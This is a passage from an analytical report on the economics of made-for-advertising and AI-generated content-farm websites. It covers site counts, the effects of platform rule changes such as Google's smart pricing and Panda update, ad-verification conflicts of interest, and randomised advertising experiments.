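Under one instruction, the model must put the most sensational points in the first five to ten slides, but the later ones can be slightly less shocking. In Rijo's example, a bought visitor becomes profitable after five or six pages, so the most sensational material appears where the operator most needs people to keep clicking. Another template is for a personality quiz with exactly 100 questions, each on its own slide, and only two possible results. The image instructions specify pictures that look like casual smartphone photos,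 not AI-generated images. Site investigations rarely provide such direct evidence of an operator's intent.

Nagornov and colleagues put the cost of content at 4 cents a slide. At that rate the longest articles, with 56 slides, cost $2.24, so Rijo's figure of about $2.25 per article is a maximum. A 20-slide article would cost 80 cents. The 4 cents may cover only the picture, since the exposed settings include the name of an image generator, but the text of a slide is just one short paragraph and probably adds little.

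Each slide can hold eight banners that reload every few seconds, so a visitor who reaches the end of the longest article sees at least 448 ads. But the operator has to pay to attract visitors. At 5 cents a click, 1,000 visitors cost $50, more than 20 times the cost of the longest article. Articles were already a small expense before AI made them cheaper. AI may have a larger effect on the number of sites, because an operator who loses a domain to a block list can fill another for very little money. This supports ANA's doubts about exclusion lists.

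Operators can also exploit the reputation of existing publishers. DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (2025) described an earlier network of more than 200 properties, mostly AI-written, that often imitated legitimate publishers. Brown Brothers Media bought struggling news sites and filled them with AI content. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) reported that the company stopped publishing after an investigation by the news site Futurism, but noted that the halt might be temporary.

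### Counting AI slop

Ad requests from AI slop pages rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September, according to DoubleVerify data reported in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026). In the second quarter, there were more than five times as many such sites as a year earlier, with four times the traffic. Average traffic per site therefore fell by at least a fifth, which suggests that the growth came from new sites rather than larger audiences per site. Better detection could produce the same pattern if it added many small sites that DoubleVerify had previously missed.

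The September number is still small for this market. The 21 advertisers in ANA's first study bought about 7 billion impressions a month, roughly 1.5 billion of them on MFA sites. DoubleVerify sees only part of the market, but it counts requests, many of which never lead to an ad.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, counts websites that are AI content farms. Its total was 1,121 in November 2024 (O'Connor, 2024, *Watch Out*) and 3,006, in 16 languages, as of March 2026 (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*). That is an average increase of about 118 a month, but NewsGuard (2026) put the current rate at 300 to 500 a month.

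Some of this acceleration may come from a change of method. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites* explains that NewsGuard's analysts made their first count in 2023 by searching for phrases that chatbots often produce. That search would mostly catch careless operators. NewsGuard now uses AI-detection software, and its analysts check the results. Its published criteria also differ, since the tracker requires strong evidence that nobody supervises the content closely and the announcement of the new system omits this condition.

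Not all of the sites exist to sell ads. NewsGuard linked 358 of them, about 12 percent, to a pro-Russian influence operation. Others do earn advertising money. One published a false story that Coca-Cola, which does not sponsor the Super Bowl, had threatened to drop its sponsorship of the game, and the page carried ads for Expedia, AT&T and several other large brands.

The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has found more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone, according to *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026). That is five times NewsGuard's total for all 16 languages, so the count depends heavily on who is counting and how. Manach also found that fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites, or more than 25 each on average. The number of operators may be more useful than the number of sites, since one person with an AI system can quickly add dozens of domains.

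### Revenue, and who does the counting

None of these counts measures income. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that use AI-generated pictures of women to draw people to pages full of ads. DoubleVerify measured more than 2 million visits a month. It could not determine the total revenue, but estimated that one network could earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year.

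The verification company Integral Ad Science (IAS) found that 2.0 percent of the mobile web display ads it measured in 2025 ran on MFA sites, compared with 0.5 percent on desktop, according to PPC Land's *Advertisers face 4 times higher MFA rate on mobile web display*. These rates depend on IAS's own classification, and other advertisers may have higher rates because IAS's clients were already concerned enough to pay for verification.

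Most of these investigators also sell a remedy. DoubleVerify's account of AutoBait promotes its tool for avoiding AI slop, and NewsGuard licenses its list to advertisers. Adalytics sells data analysis to advertisers, though it says that no publisher or ad-tech company funds its research. A detection company benefits from reporting that the problem is large across the market but small among its own clients. DoubleVerify reports rapid growth in slop while describing its clients as fully protected from AutoBait and similar schemes. In its January 2024 sample, Adalytics found code from both DoubleVerify and IAS attached to ads on MFA sites, although a client may have hired them only to measure its ads, not to block sites.

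## What happened when platforms changed the metric or the rules

Records from before and after a rule change can show what producers do when the source of their income changes, which investigators' snapshots of web pages can't. None of the changes below was a controlled experiment. Something else usually changed in the same months, and often the only figures come from the company that made the change.

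### Smart pricing

In March 2003, Google launched AdSense, which places ads on other people's websites. Advertisers paid for each click, and Google shared the money with the site's owner. An advertiser set one maximum bid for clicks from the whole network, so a click from a junk page could cost as much as one from a careful product review. Many operators built thin "made for AdSense" pages to profit from this.

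On April 1, 2004, Google told site owners that it would start adjusting the price of each click to its expected value to the advertiser, a system it called smart pricing. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdSense's New Update* (2004) reprinted the email, in which Google explained that a click on a camera ad may be worth less from a page of photography tips than from a camera review. Google told advertisers that it could charge less for a click if its data showed that the click was less likely to lead to a sale, registration, phone call or newsletter sign-up, according to Search Engine Journal.

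Suppose a click is worth $1.00 to an advertiser on site A and $0.20 on site B, and the two sites supply equally many clicks. If the advertiser has to make one bid for both sites, it can pay up to $0.60 per click before losing money. With accurate discounts, it can bid $1.00 and pay only $0.20 per click on site B. If we ignore Google's share, a site B owner who spends $0.40 to obtain each click makes $0.20 per click under the first rule and loses $0.20 under the second.

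The two sites together earn $1.20 per pair of clicks either way, so this example doesn't show whether publishers gain overall. Calvert (2012), who worked in AdSense sales, wrote in *Smart Pricing may increase average publisher revenue* that opinion was divided on this. In his model, advertisers bid more because the discounts protect them, and total revenue can rise. He made no claim about the effect on any real network.

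Measurements of the real effect are poor. In *What has April's Smart Pricing done for publishers?*, an anonymous publisher, irock (2004), reported that earnings per click fell 40 percent after the change and were back at their old average by mid-May. Google announced a new method of matching ads to pages in the same email as Smart Pricing, so even a large sample of such reports would mix the effects of the two changes.

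The rule did give owners a reason to care about what happened after the click. Google's *The facts about smart pricing* (2005) told them that a page with few clicks could still be among their best if those clicks led to sales. Google seems to have set the discount per account instead of per site, based on second-hand comments from its support staff reported in Search Engine Roundtable's *1 Stinker Can Kill You With Smart Pricing* (2005). If so, an owner with one bad site out of ten would earn less from all ten. The owner could close the bad site, but could also move it to a different account.

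In the camera example, paying by sales can also reduce the income of honest publishers. A page of photography tips may be excellent, but its readers are not about to buy a camera. Money therefore moves away from such useful pages, as well as from junk, and toward pages people read shortly before they buy.

### Why the arbitrage survived

Three years later, operators were still buying visitors through Google's search ads and earning more from AdSense than the visitors cost. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google To Shut Down AdSense Arbitrageurs* (2007) gives the figures as 20 cents paid for a click and 25 cents earned from one. A further 20 percent discount would have eliminated that margin, so smart pricing had evidently not pushed these sites' earnings below the cost of their traffic. Some operators said they made $70,000 a month.

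Missing data may be part of the explanation. In 2006 an outside expert examined how Google detected invalid clicks, which people or bots make only to run up a charge. The resulting *Tuzhilin Report* found that many advertisers chose not to tell Google which clicks led to sales, and that most sales came long after the click. For these reasons, Google's click filters did not use sales data. Smart pricing could wait longer for that data than the filters could, but it had to work with the same incomplete records.

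The visitors may also have been real buyers. Someone who searches for a camera, clicks an ad for a thin page and then clicks a second ad there is quite likely to buy one. The second advertiser gets a credited sale, although it could have reached the same person through the search engine without paying for an ad on the thin page. Smart pricing used credited sales, which don't show whether the thin page contributed anything.

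A figure that Google gave Tuzhilin fits this account. Credited sales per advertising dollar were not significantly lower on partner sites than on Google's own search pages. Tuzhilin took this as indirect evidence that the click filters worked, but accurate discounts on poor clicks would produce the same result. Advertisers could then get fair value, by this measure, from a network that still contained a great deal of junk traffic, and operators who obtained that traffic cheaply enough could still profit at the discounted prices.

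In May 2007 Google changed who could use AdSense. Publishers reported that Google had emailed them to say it would close their accounts on June 1 and pay them what it owed. In one email, Google called the business model a poor fit for AdSense. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Speaks Up on Disabling Arbitrage Accounts* (2007) quotes a Google representative who acknowledged the decision to close "certain AdSense accounts" but gave no reasons or numbers.

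The aftermath is known only from forum posts, which Search Engine Roundtable's *A Look at How Google's MFA Shutdown Impact AdSense Publishers* (2007) collected a month later. Most publishers who posted saw fewer ads for made-for-AdSense sites on their own pages. One saw more parked domains (web addresses with little on them except ads) and more thin .tv sites. Another reported a slightly higher click rate but much lower revenue per thousand page views. This is plausible because arbitrage operators also bought ads on ordinary sites, so closing their accounts removed some bidders. A third publisher's revenue was down 35 percent from a year earlier but within 5 percent of the previous month's, so the closures probably don't explain most of the fall.

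### When the seller does the measuring

Under smart pricing, Google estimated the value of each click, set the discount and kept a share of what the advertiser paid. In 2005 it said it earned less as a result, and that publishers would eventually benefit from a larger pool of advertisers. Customers sued in March 2011. They alleged that Google failed to deliver some promised discounts between 2004 and 2012. Google agreed to pay $100 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google pays $100M to settle class-action lawsuit over advertising practices* (2025), and a judge gave the settlement final approval in 2025, according to Law360's *Woods v. Google, LLC*.

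The settlement doesn't establish that Google withheld the discounts. It also covers a separate complaint about ads shown outside the places advertisers had chosen, so the sum can't be used to estimate the disputed discounts. But the case shows how hard it was for customers to check whether Google had applied them. The plaintiffs asked for more than 910,000 pages of documents and several terabytes of click data, and the case took 14 years.

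Tuzhilin described a similar difficulty with invalid clicks. Google gave advertisers daily totals but would not say whether it had counted a particular click as valid, because the details would help fraudsters evade its filters. Until March 2005, it also charged for the second click when somebody double-clicked an ad. Dropping that charge noticeably reduced Google's revenue, and Tuzhilin could not see why the company had taken so long to do it.

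He still judged Google's efforts reasonable. The money it could make from invalid clicks was small compared with what it would lose if advertisers stopped trusting it. This is a good reason a seller might measure honestly, but it only holds if advertisers can notice when the seller doesn't.

### The Panda update

Search engines send visitors to websites, which earn advertising money from them. On February 24, 2011, Google changed its ranking to push down sites that added little for users, copied from other sites or were "just not very useful". Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) reported that the change affected 11.8 percent of queries. The search industry later called the change Panda.

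Moore, Leontiadis and Christin (2011) were, by chance, already recording search results for *Fashion Crimes*. They searched Google and Yahoo for currently popular terms every four hours from July 2010 to late April 2011, looking for sites that filled pages about popular topics with copied snippets and ads. A classifier assessed each site by its links to its own pages, its links to other sites and whether it carried advertising. Yahoo's results were identical to Bing's, so the two serve as a partial comparison group for Google.

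| Made-for-AdSense sites, popular search terms | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of Google's top ten results | 3.1% | 0.47% | −85% |
| Share of Yahoo/Bing's top ten results | 2.0% | 0.56% | −72% |
| Estimated monthly visits from Google | 3.36 million | 1.79 million | −47% |
| Estimated monthly visits from Yahoo/Bing | 1.30 million | 1.45 million | +11% |
| Estimated monthly revenue of all the sites | $106,000 | $74,000 | −30% |

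Panda may not explain the whole 85 percent, because the sites also fell on Yahoo and Bing. Some operators may have given up after losing their Google traffic, in which case Panda also caused part of the fall on the other two search engines. Or something unrelated to Panda may have lowered the sites' rankings everywhere.

The method could also have created some of the decline. Moore and colleagues classified only sites that had appeared for at least 20 different terms during the nine months. A site that opened in March 2011 had only a few weeks to reach 20, so new junk sites were more likely than older ones to be left out of the count on both search engines. If all these other influences affected both engines equally, the share on Google still fell by nearly half beyond what Yahoo's fall would predict.

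The visit figures show a smaller change than the shares. Moore and colleagues couldn't observe the traffic, so they estimated visits from each result's position and the popularity of the search term. The junk results that remained on Google each attracted roughly three and a half times as many estimated visits as before, evidently because they were in better positions or on more popular terms. Counting results alone would therefore overstate what users gained.

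Many of these sites also seem to have stayed viable after Panda. Their visitors came free from search, so a 30 percent drop in revenue didn't necessarily make them unprofitable. Moore and colleagues estimated that servers for the largest cluster, 193 sites, cost at most about $21,700 a month. They warned that operators might switch to distributing malware, which could earn similar sums from the same search terms, but did not observe such a shift.

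Google had a conflict of interest because 81 percent of the junk sites carried its ads. Visits from Google's results to sites with Google ads fell 41 percent, while visits to sites with other ads fell 93 percent. The difference probably comes from the sites rather than from favouritism, because sites with Google ads also did better on Yahoo and Bing, whose rankings Google did not control. Visits from those two search engines rose 18 percent for sites with Google ads and fell 75 percent for sites with other ads.

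### How content farms responded

Panda's best-known target was Demand Media, which owned the how-to site eHow and paid freelancers to write articles on whatever people searched for. It published about 2 million articles in a year, according to an analyst in Fortune's *Analysts like Demand Media its writers not so much* (2011).

Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google's algorithm update?*, reported that the first round missed eHow while competitors such as Mahalo fell, so Demand Media stood to gain. In April, Google (2011) extended the change to all its English-language users and began, in some cases, to count how often people blocked a site from their results. The extension affected a further 2 percent of US queries. Blocks come from people who have seen the site, so they reflect what searchers want more closely than anything an owner can put on the page.

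Adweek's *Demand Media* reported that the research firm Sistrix then estimated a 66 percent drop in eHow's search visibility, which Demand Media called significantly overstated. The company later reported a 20 percent fall in search referrals. Both figures could be right, because Sistrix measured positions in search results and Demand Media counted visitors, but Demand Media also had investors to reassure. Bdaily (2011) gives larger falls for other sites on similar visibility measures, with wiseGEEK down 74 percent and the review site Ciao down 94 percent.

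Demand Media announced that it would remove a large part of eHow's user-written content and take other articles down for fact-checking and editing. If it did so, a producer withdrew weak material because Google had changed its ranking, which is the response Google wanted. A furniture store worried about its ranking instead hired a freelancer to add "more romance" to its product descriptions at $1 each, and she wrote 20 an hour, according to Poynter (2011).

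Google's Panda update also hurt some ordinary publishers. The technology blog Digital Inspiration lost much of its Google traffic from the day of the change, according to its post *Site Traffic Improves Two Weeks After Google's Panda Update*. It asked Google to reconsider but learned that an appeal might not help, because an algorithm, not a person, had lowered its ranking. Its traffic later improved. A single blog can't show how often this happened, and the owners who complained most publicly were not necessarily the ones Google had misjudged.

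None of these sources measured article quality before and after the changes, so they can't test the theoretical result that making a metric harder to game may lower quality when users are free to leave.

### The viewability standard and ads.txt

Two later changes were meant to give advertisers better information about each impression. In 2014 the Media Rating Council, a US body that audits audience measurement, cleared the industry to buy and sell ads based on viewable impressions. Advertisers could then pay only for ads that counted as viewable. Before, they had often paid for any ad that loaded.

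The 2014 move to paying for viewable ads ended payment for ads at the bottom of pages that nobody scrolled down. It also gave publishers a reason to fix ads to the screen and reload them. The evidence for this second effect comes from a later period, when ANA's first audit found that the open market had both the most made-for-advertising impressions and the highest viewability. But viewability is only one influence on where made-for-advertising sites sell their space. Mobile browsing, automated buying and social networks that sold cheap clicks all grew in the same decade. Comparing the same sites' layouts before and after 2014 would provide better evidence.

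The second change targeted sellers who misrepresented which site they were selling ads on. A seller could once label its bid requests with the name of a newspaper it had nothing to do with and collect the newspaper's prices. In 2017 the industry introduced ads.txt, a public list of the sellers a site has authorised, to stop this. *Before & After* (2024) explains that a buyer can compare the seller in a bid request with the list on the site the request names, and refuse if the seller is missing.

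The check depends on publishers keeping honest lists and on buyers reading them. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024) cites earlier research that found relatively low adoption and serious misrepresentation, and adds that nobody enforces the standard. The shared accounts that Papadogiannakis and colleagues found can also let a false address pass the check.

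Even a perfect ads.txt would not stop MFA sites. Rijo points out that most of them publish the file and identify themselves correctly. A buyer can use it to verify which site it is paying for, but this helps only if someone has decided not to buy ads on MFA sites.

### The exclusions of 2023 to 2026

Made-for-advertising (MFA) sites accounted for about 15 percent of open-web auctions in 2021 and 20 percent in 2022, according to Jounce Media's founder. Most of the industry acted against them only after the Association of National Advertisers (ANA) published the first results of its audit on June 19, 2023.

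The responses came quickly:

- Sharethrough removed MFA sites from the private deals covered by its June 2023 promise, where they had made up 9 percent of the supply.
- The verification company DoubleVerify released a filter for DSPs on September 14, 2023, and divided MFA sites into high, medium and low tiers early the next year.
- The trade bodies published their shared definition in the same month, September 2023.
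- The ad company Teads declared its supply free of MFA sites in March 2024.
- Taboola, which supplies many of these sites with visitors, applied Jounce Media's list to its Taboola Select network on October 2, 2024.

By 2025 MFA spending in ANA's benchmark had fallen steeply, but the records don't show which responses caused the drop. The responses overlapped, several used the same firm's list, and the benchmark's participants were also getting reports on their own spending.

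These responses differ in how many buyers they affect. When an SSP removes a site, all the buyers who use that SSP lose access to it, whether or not they asked for the removal. A filter in a DSP protects only the clients who switch it on, and the site can sell the same impression to somebody else. An inclusion list gives the advertiser that adopts it the most protection, because new sites are excluded by default, but it does nothing for other advertisers. Removal by an SSP should therefore reduce the supply more per decision than the other two, provided that the site can't move to a less careful SSP. The wide differences between SSPs in ANA's first audit suggest that less careful ones were available.

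It is still unclear whether the supply of made-for-advertising sites shrank or only lost its more careful customers. *Ad Fraud and Made-for-Advertising Sites* (2026), from KampaignLab's marketing blog, asserts that the supply grew, which would fit the rise in DoubleVerify's counts of AI slop sites.

### Whether the money moved to other weak supply

KampaignLab also asserts that ad fraud migrated to connected television, which is reasonable because prices there are high, measurement is unreliable, and money wasted there would not appear in ANA's MFA share. But connected television has a large share of ANA's benchmark because ANA decided to include it, so that share doesn't show that advertisers moved their old MFA budgets there. Showing that would require records of the same advertisers across formats and a test of what the television ads achieved.

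Of these cases, only Panda has displacement figures, and they are small. Junk sites lost about 1.58 million estimated monthly visits from Google and gained about 0.15 million from Yahoo and Bing, or 9 percent of the loss. The records end two months after the change, when operators had had little time to adapt. The parked domains that a publisher noticed in 2007 may also have been displaced arbitrage, but one anecdote isn't enough evidence to establish that.

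Filters can also take money from good publishers. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of MFA impressions and wrongly blocks 2 percent of ordinary ones. If MFA sites supply 15 percent of impressions, about 11 percent of the impressions it blocks are ordinary. If the MFA share falls to 1 percent, that figure rises to about 69 percent, even though the filter's error rates haven't changed.

The numbers are invented, and measuring real error rates would require an independent check of blocked sites. DoubleVerify's three tiers and the trade bodies' loose definition suggest that many sites fall near the line. Publishers that buy some of their readers or run many ads are the most likely to lose sales because they were blocked by mistake. Some filters also exclude a fixed share of supply by design. One that the attention-measurement firm Adelaide offers in Amazon's DSP excludes MFA sites and also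 the tenth of supply with the lowest attention scores, however good the supply becomes.

### Watch time and meaningful interactions

Social platforms have changed their metrics for every producer at once. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos largely by how many people clicked on them, and uploaders used misleading titles and pictures to attract clicks. YouTube then began to rank by how long people watched. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20 percent.

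A fall that sudden comes from reordering existing videos, because uploaders had not yet had time to make different ones. The uploaders' own response is harder to identify. The new metric made longer videos more attractive to make, but so did YouTube's decision to let creators place ads in the middle of videos above a minimum length. Watch time is a better guide than clicks to whether a video delivers what its title promised. But people can keep watching a video and regret it afterwards, so producers could still game the new metric in a different way.

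In January 2018 Facebook changed its feed to favour what it called meaningful social interactions. The new score gave comments and reshares much more weight than likes. Facebook said it wanted people to have more contact with friends and family and spend less time passively watching video.

The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021, citing internal documents, that Facebook's researchers had found publishers and political parties shifting their posts towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative had risen from about half to 80 percent because of the change. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, had complained to Facebook that divisive posts did best and that his staff felt pressure to make more of them.

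These reports are unusual because producers named the metric as the reason for what they did. But they are also estimates by people with something to gain from blaming Facebook. Polish politics was growing more bitter in those years, so a party might have become more negative anyway. Counting the same parties' negative posts on Facebook and on a platform that did not change its ranking would separate the two explanations better than the parties' recollections.

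### Comparing the feedback structures

The table compares the cases on four points. "Payment" includes visitors and reach as well as money. On social platforms and search engines, the user bears the loss by losing time.

| Change | What earns payment | Who measures | Entry | Delay before the loss is known | Weak supply afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smart pricing, 2004 | Expected sales or sign-ups | Google, which shares the revenue | Open | Short if the advertiser tracks sales | Arbitrage continued for three years |
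| AdSense closures, 2007 | Unchanged | Google | Closed to known arbitrageurs | Unchanged | Less of it, by forum accounts |
| Panda, 2011 | Estimated quality of the site | Google, which sells ads on many of the sites | Open | Short for the searcher, longer for Google | Fell sharply in popular searches |
| YouTube, 2012 | Time watched | YouTube | Open | Short for the viewer | Unclear |
| Viewability, 2014 | Ad on the screen | Verification companies | Open | Long, often never known | Unclear |
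| ads.txt, 2017 | Unchanged | Publisher declares, buyer checks | Open to anyone who declares | Unchanged | MFA sites unaffected |
| Facebook, 2018 | Comments and reshares | Facebook | Open | At least months | More divisive posts, by internal reports |
| Exclusions, 2023–2026 | Mostly unchanged | Vendors that sell filters | Screened by some SSPs and buyers | Months, for ANA's participants | Fell sharply in their spending |

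The evidence is strongest for screened entry. The closures of 2007 and the exclusions after 2023 both restricted who could sell while leaving the payment rule mostly alone, and each time weak supply seems to have fallen among the affected buyers. Two comparisons, each made at a single date, are consistent with this. Tuzhilin found that most invalid clicks came from small self-service publishers and very few from the large publishers Google dealt with directly, and ANA found almost no MFA impressions in private deals with ten sites or fewer. But some of the difference would exist even without screening, because a large newspaper has a reputation to lose and a blogger may not.

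Smart pricing could have had a large effect on arbitrage or almost none. Google applied the rule with patchy sales data, and there is no record of how much arbitrage there would have been otherwise, so the fact that arbitrage survived doesn't show that paying on a later outcome fails. Delaying payment helps only if the later event is closer to what the user or the company wants. On Facebook, for example, a comment comes after a click and takes more effort, but it isn't necessarily closer to what either of them wants.

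The evidence about measurement by companies with a stake in the result is mixed. Google demoted sites that earned it advertising revenue, but it also faced a lawsuit over discounts it had promised to calculate. Verification companies have less to gain from each sale, yet they certified a great many impressions on MFA sites as viewable. In these cases, the choice of what to measure seems to have mattered more than the measurer's honesty, but the cases are too few and differ in too many other ways to rank the two confidently.

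Delay is the hardest factor to isolate. MFA sites grew for about three years before ANA told its members what they were buying, and many companies then acted within months. Google acted in 2011 after a series of prominent press reports about manipulated search results. In both cases the public learned of the problem when the companies did, so embarrassment may have prompted them to act as much as the losses did. An advertiser that received the same figures privately, with no list of sites ready to block, might have reacted far more slowly.

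## Randomised experiments in advertising and social feeds

When a platform changes its rules for everyone, nobody is left under the old rules to compare with. A randomised experiment creates that comparison group by randomly assigning who sees an ad or whose feed changes. Advertisers have used such experiments to measure how far the sales credited to ads exceed the sales that ads cause. Researchers have used them to test what happens when feeds stop ranking posts by engagement alone. Experiments on producers are much rarer, and most of them vary the size of the reward rather than what earns it.

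### eBay's search ads

In 2012 eBay was paying search engines to show its ads, even to people who had searched for "eBay". The economists Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis worked with the company to test whether those ads produced extra sales, and published the results in 2015. When eBay stopped buying ads on its own name from Yahoo and Microsoft, clicks on the free link to eBay in the search results replaced 99.5 percent of the lost ad clicks.

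In a second test, which covered ads on other searches, eBay stopped its Google search ads in a sample of cities and kept them running elsewhere. The return was −63 percent, or about 37 cents back for each dollar spent, according to a research review by Gordon, Jerath and colleagues (2020), *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets*. eBay had believed that the ads generated extra sales, and a conventional analysis, which relates ad spending to sales without an experiment, put the return above 1,600 percent. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found that the ads did win some new and infrequent customers, but most of the spending went to clicks by regular customers who would have bought anyway.

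eBay was an unusual advertiser, because its free links ranked high and competitors seldom bid on the same searches. Gordon and colleagues describe two follow-ups with different results. The car-information site Edmunds.com lost half of its paid traffic when it stopped advertising on its own name. And on Microsoft's search engine Bing, competitors could lure away people searching for most other online retailers if the retailer did not buy the ad itself. Credited sales alone would not have told an advertiser whether it was in eBay's position or Edmunds.com's.

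After the press reported the eBay results, 11 percent of the Bing advertisers in a position like eBay's stopped buying ads on their own names. They seem to have stopped without running their own tests, since experimentation among these firms hardly changed.

### A bidder that learns to buy existing customers

Suppose a shop's bidding software can show ads to two groups (the numbers here are invented). Of every 1,000 people who recently left a full basket on the shop's site, 100 would buy without seeing an ad and 102 would buy after seeing one. Of every 1,000 newcomers, 5 would buy without an ad and 10 with one. If attribution credits the ad with every buyer who saw it, the basket owners look about ten times as valuable as the newcomers, with 102 sales against 10. But the ad causes only two extra sales among the basket owners, compared with five among the newcomers.

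The bidder starts by dividing its ads equally. After each round, it divides the next round's ads in proportion to the credited sales from each group. If $x_t$ is the share of ads that go to basket owners, then

$$x_{t+1} = \frac{102\,x_t}{102\,x_t + 10\,(1-x_t)}$$

| Round | Share shown to basket owners | Credited sales per 1,000 ads | Extra sales per 1,000 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56 | 3.5 |
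| 2 | 91% | 94 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 99% | 101 | 2.0 |

Credited sales rise by 80 percent in two rounds while extra sales fall by 42 percent, even though no website has changed anything. Website owners can widen this gap by placing ads where likely buyers will pass, as the AdSense arbitrageurs did when they bought visitors from Google's search ads.

### Why extra sales are hard to learn from

A bidder that maximised extra sales would avoid this mistake, but it would need a reliable estimate of them. The easiest method is to compare people who saw an ad with similar people who did not. Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues (2019) tested this method on 15 Facebook campaigns for which they also had randomised results. In half of the campaigns, its estimates were off by about a factor of three, even after detailed adjustments for people's characteristics and behaviour. Facebook employees took part in the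 study, although its results showed the limits of the company's own data.

Randomised tests avoid this bias, but their results are often too imprecise to use. Gordon and colleagues cite 25 display-ad experiments, each with at least 500,000 people. Most of the confidence intervals for the return on spending were more than 100 percentage points wide, and the narrowest was more than 50 points wide.

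A calculation shows why. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of spending from person to person and each group has $n$ people, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

$$\text{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Suppose $\sigma$ is $80, the campaign costs 20 cents per person, and the shop keeps half of each sale as profit. The campaign breaks even if it raises average spending by 40 cents. With 500,000 people in each group, the standard error is 16 cents, so the 95 percent confidence interval extends about 31 cents either way. A campaign that exactly broke even could appear to have lost or gained 78 percent. To distinguish it from one with a 10 percent return, the advertiser would need about 31 million people in each group.

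The average campaign in the ANA's first audit ran on 44,000 sites, and a bidder would need a separate experimental estimate for each. Credited sales and clicks give much faster feedback than experiments, so bidding software learns from them instead.

Cost is another obstacle. In older designs, the advertiser often had to pay to show the comparison group an unrelated public-service ad. Google has implemented a cheaper method called ghost ads, which records when someone in the comparison group would have seen the ad and compares those people with the ones who did see it. This cut the cost of a test by about nine-tenths. Several platforms give advertisers free testing tools, but Gordon and colleagues note that the platforms expect better results to lead to more spending. (Gordon was working for Facebook when the review came out.)

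Platforms also offer A/B tests that compare two versions of an ad. The delivery software may select a different kind of audience for each version, so a difference in sales may come from the audience rather than the ad.

### Campaigns with and without MFA sites

Nobody seems to have published a randomised test of the same campaign with and without made-for-advertising sites. Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell filters or measurement.

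Peer39's *The inventory change that drove a 3x lift in conversions* describes a transport company that had nearly 13 percent of its impressions on MFA sites. The company switched on Peer39's filter, and its conversions tripled. Peer39 mentions no comparison group. Even if the MFA impressions had produced no conversions, replacing them with ordinary ones would have raised the total by only about 15 percent (1 / 0.87), so most of the increase probably came from something else, such as the season or other changes to the campaign.

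Integral Ad Science's *Defining MFA and Ad Clutter sites* agrees, saying that MFA sites usually do well on viewability and clicks but "simply do not drive meaningful results". fraud0's *Behind the Metrics* disagrees. In a German campaign it measured, the MFA share of impressions rose from 26 to 35 percent in a month, which fraud0 did not consider bad in itself. It argues that advertisers should assess sites individually, because some MFA sites attract real visitors and a definition based on the number of ad slots can include premium publishers.

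A made-for-advertising (MFA) impression that costs 25 percent less than an ordinary one, as in ANA's audit, is the better buy if it causes more than 75 percent as many extra sales. Jounce Media estimates that MFA ads are at least 50 percent less likely to be credited with a sale, which suggests that they usually fall short of that threshold. But credited sales could exaggerate the gap if ordinary sites reach more people who were about to buy anyway, or understate it if ads on crowded MFA pages get credit for sales they didn't cause.

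Suppose the shop with the 20-cent campaign just breaks even on its ordinary ads, and its MFA ads, which take 15 percent of the budget, do nothing. Moving that money to ordinary sites would raise the average person's spending at the shop by 6 cents, and a proper test would need nearly 14 million people in each group to detect this. The shop could run a smaller test by showing one group only MFA ads and the other only ordinary ones. The difference would then be 40 cents, and about 310,000 people per group would be enough. This would measure the value of MFA ads as a class, but not the value of any particular site.

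### Telling consumers and managers where the ads run

Advertisers might also avoid bad placements because of what their customers think. *Companies inadvertently fund online misinformation despite consumer backlash* (Ahmad, Sen and colleagues, 2024) examined this for misinformation sites, which overlap only partly with MFA sites. Among the 100 most active advertisers in each year from 2019 to 2021, 79.8 percent of those using automated ad platforms appeared on misinformation sites in an average week, compared with 7.74 percent of those not using them. This comparison isn't randomised. Advertisers that use the platforms may run larger campaigns on more sites, so some of the gap might remain even if they bought their ads directly.

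In a randomised consumer experiment, Ahmad and colleagues offered 4,039 Americans a $25 gift card from a company of their choice, then told some of them that the company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites. In the control group, 4 percent switched to another company's card. The information raised that share by 13 percentage points, or by 10 points if the researchers also explained that ad platforms played a large part in placing the ads. People who switched gave up an average of about $9.85 of the card's value to them. But they chose just after reading the information, which few shoppers ever see.

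Managers were poorly informed about where their companies' ads appeared. Of 442 people recruited through executive-education programmes, only 20 percent thought their company's ads had recently appeared on misinformation sites. Of the companies that participants asked the researchers to check and that were in the data, about 81 percent had ads on such sites.

The researchers told about half of the managers, chosen at random, how much ad platforms increase these placements, and then offered information on which platforms place the fewest. The message changed what managers believed about platforms but did not increase the share who wanted this information. Among 68 managers who thought their company's ads had not appeared on such sites but were unsure, the message raised that share by 36 percentage points. The researchers call this result exploratory because the group is small and they had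 not planned the split in advance. They did not measure managers' later spending, so the experiment doesn't show whether informed companies stop advertising on these sites.

### Engagement and what users say they want

On social feeds, the usual proxy is engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared it with users' stated preferences in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets in the engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated both sets in a random order. The study was an audit rather than a randomised trial of feeds, but comparing the two sets for the same person controls for many differences between users.

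The table gives the effect of engagement ranking relative to the chronological feed. The unit is the standard deviation in the chronological feed.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
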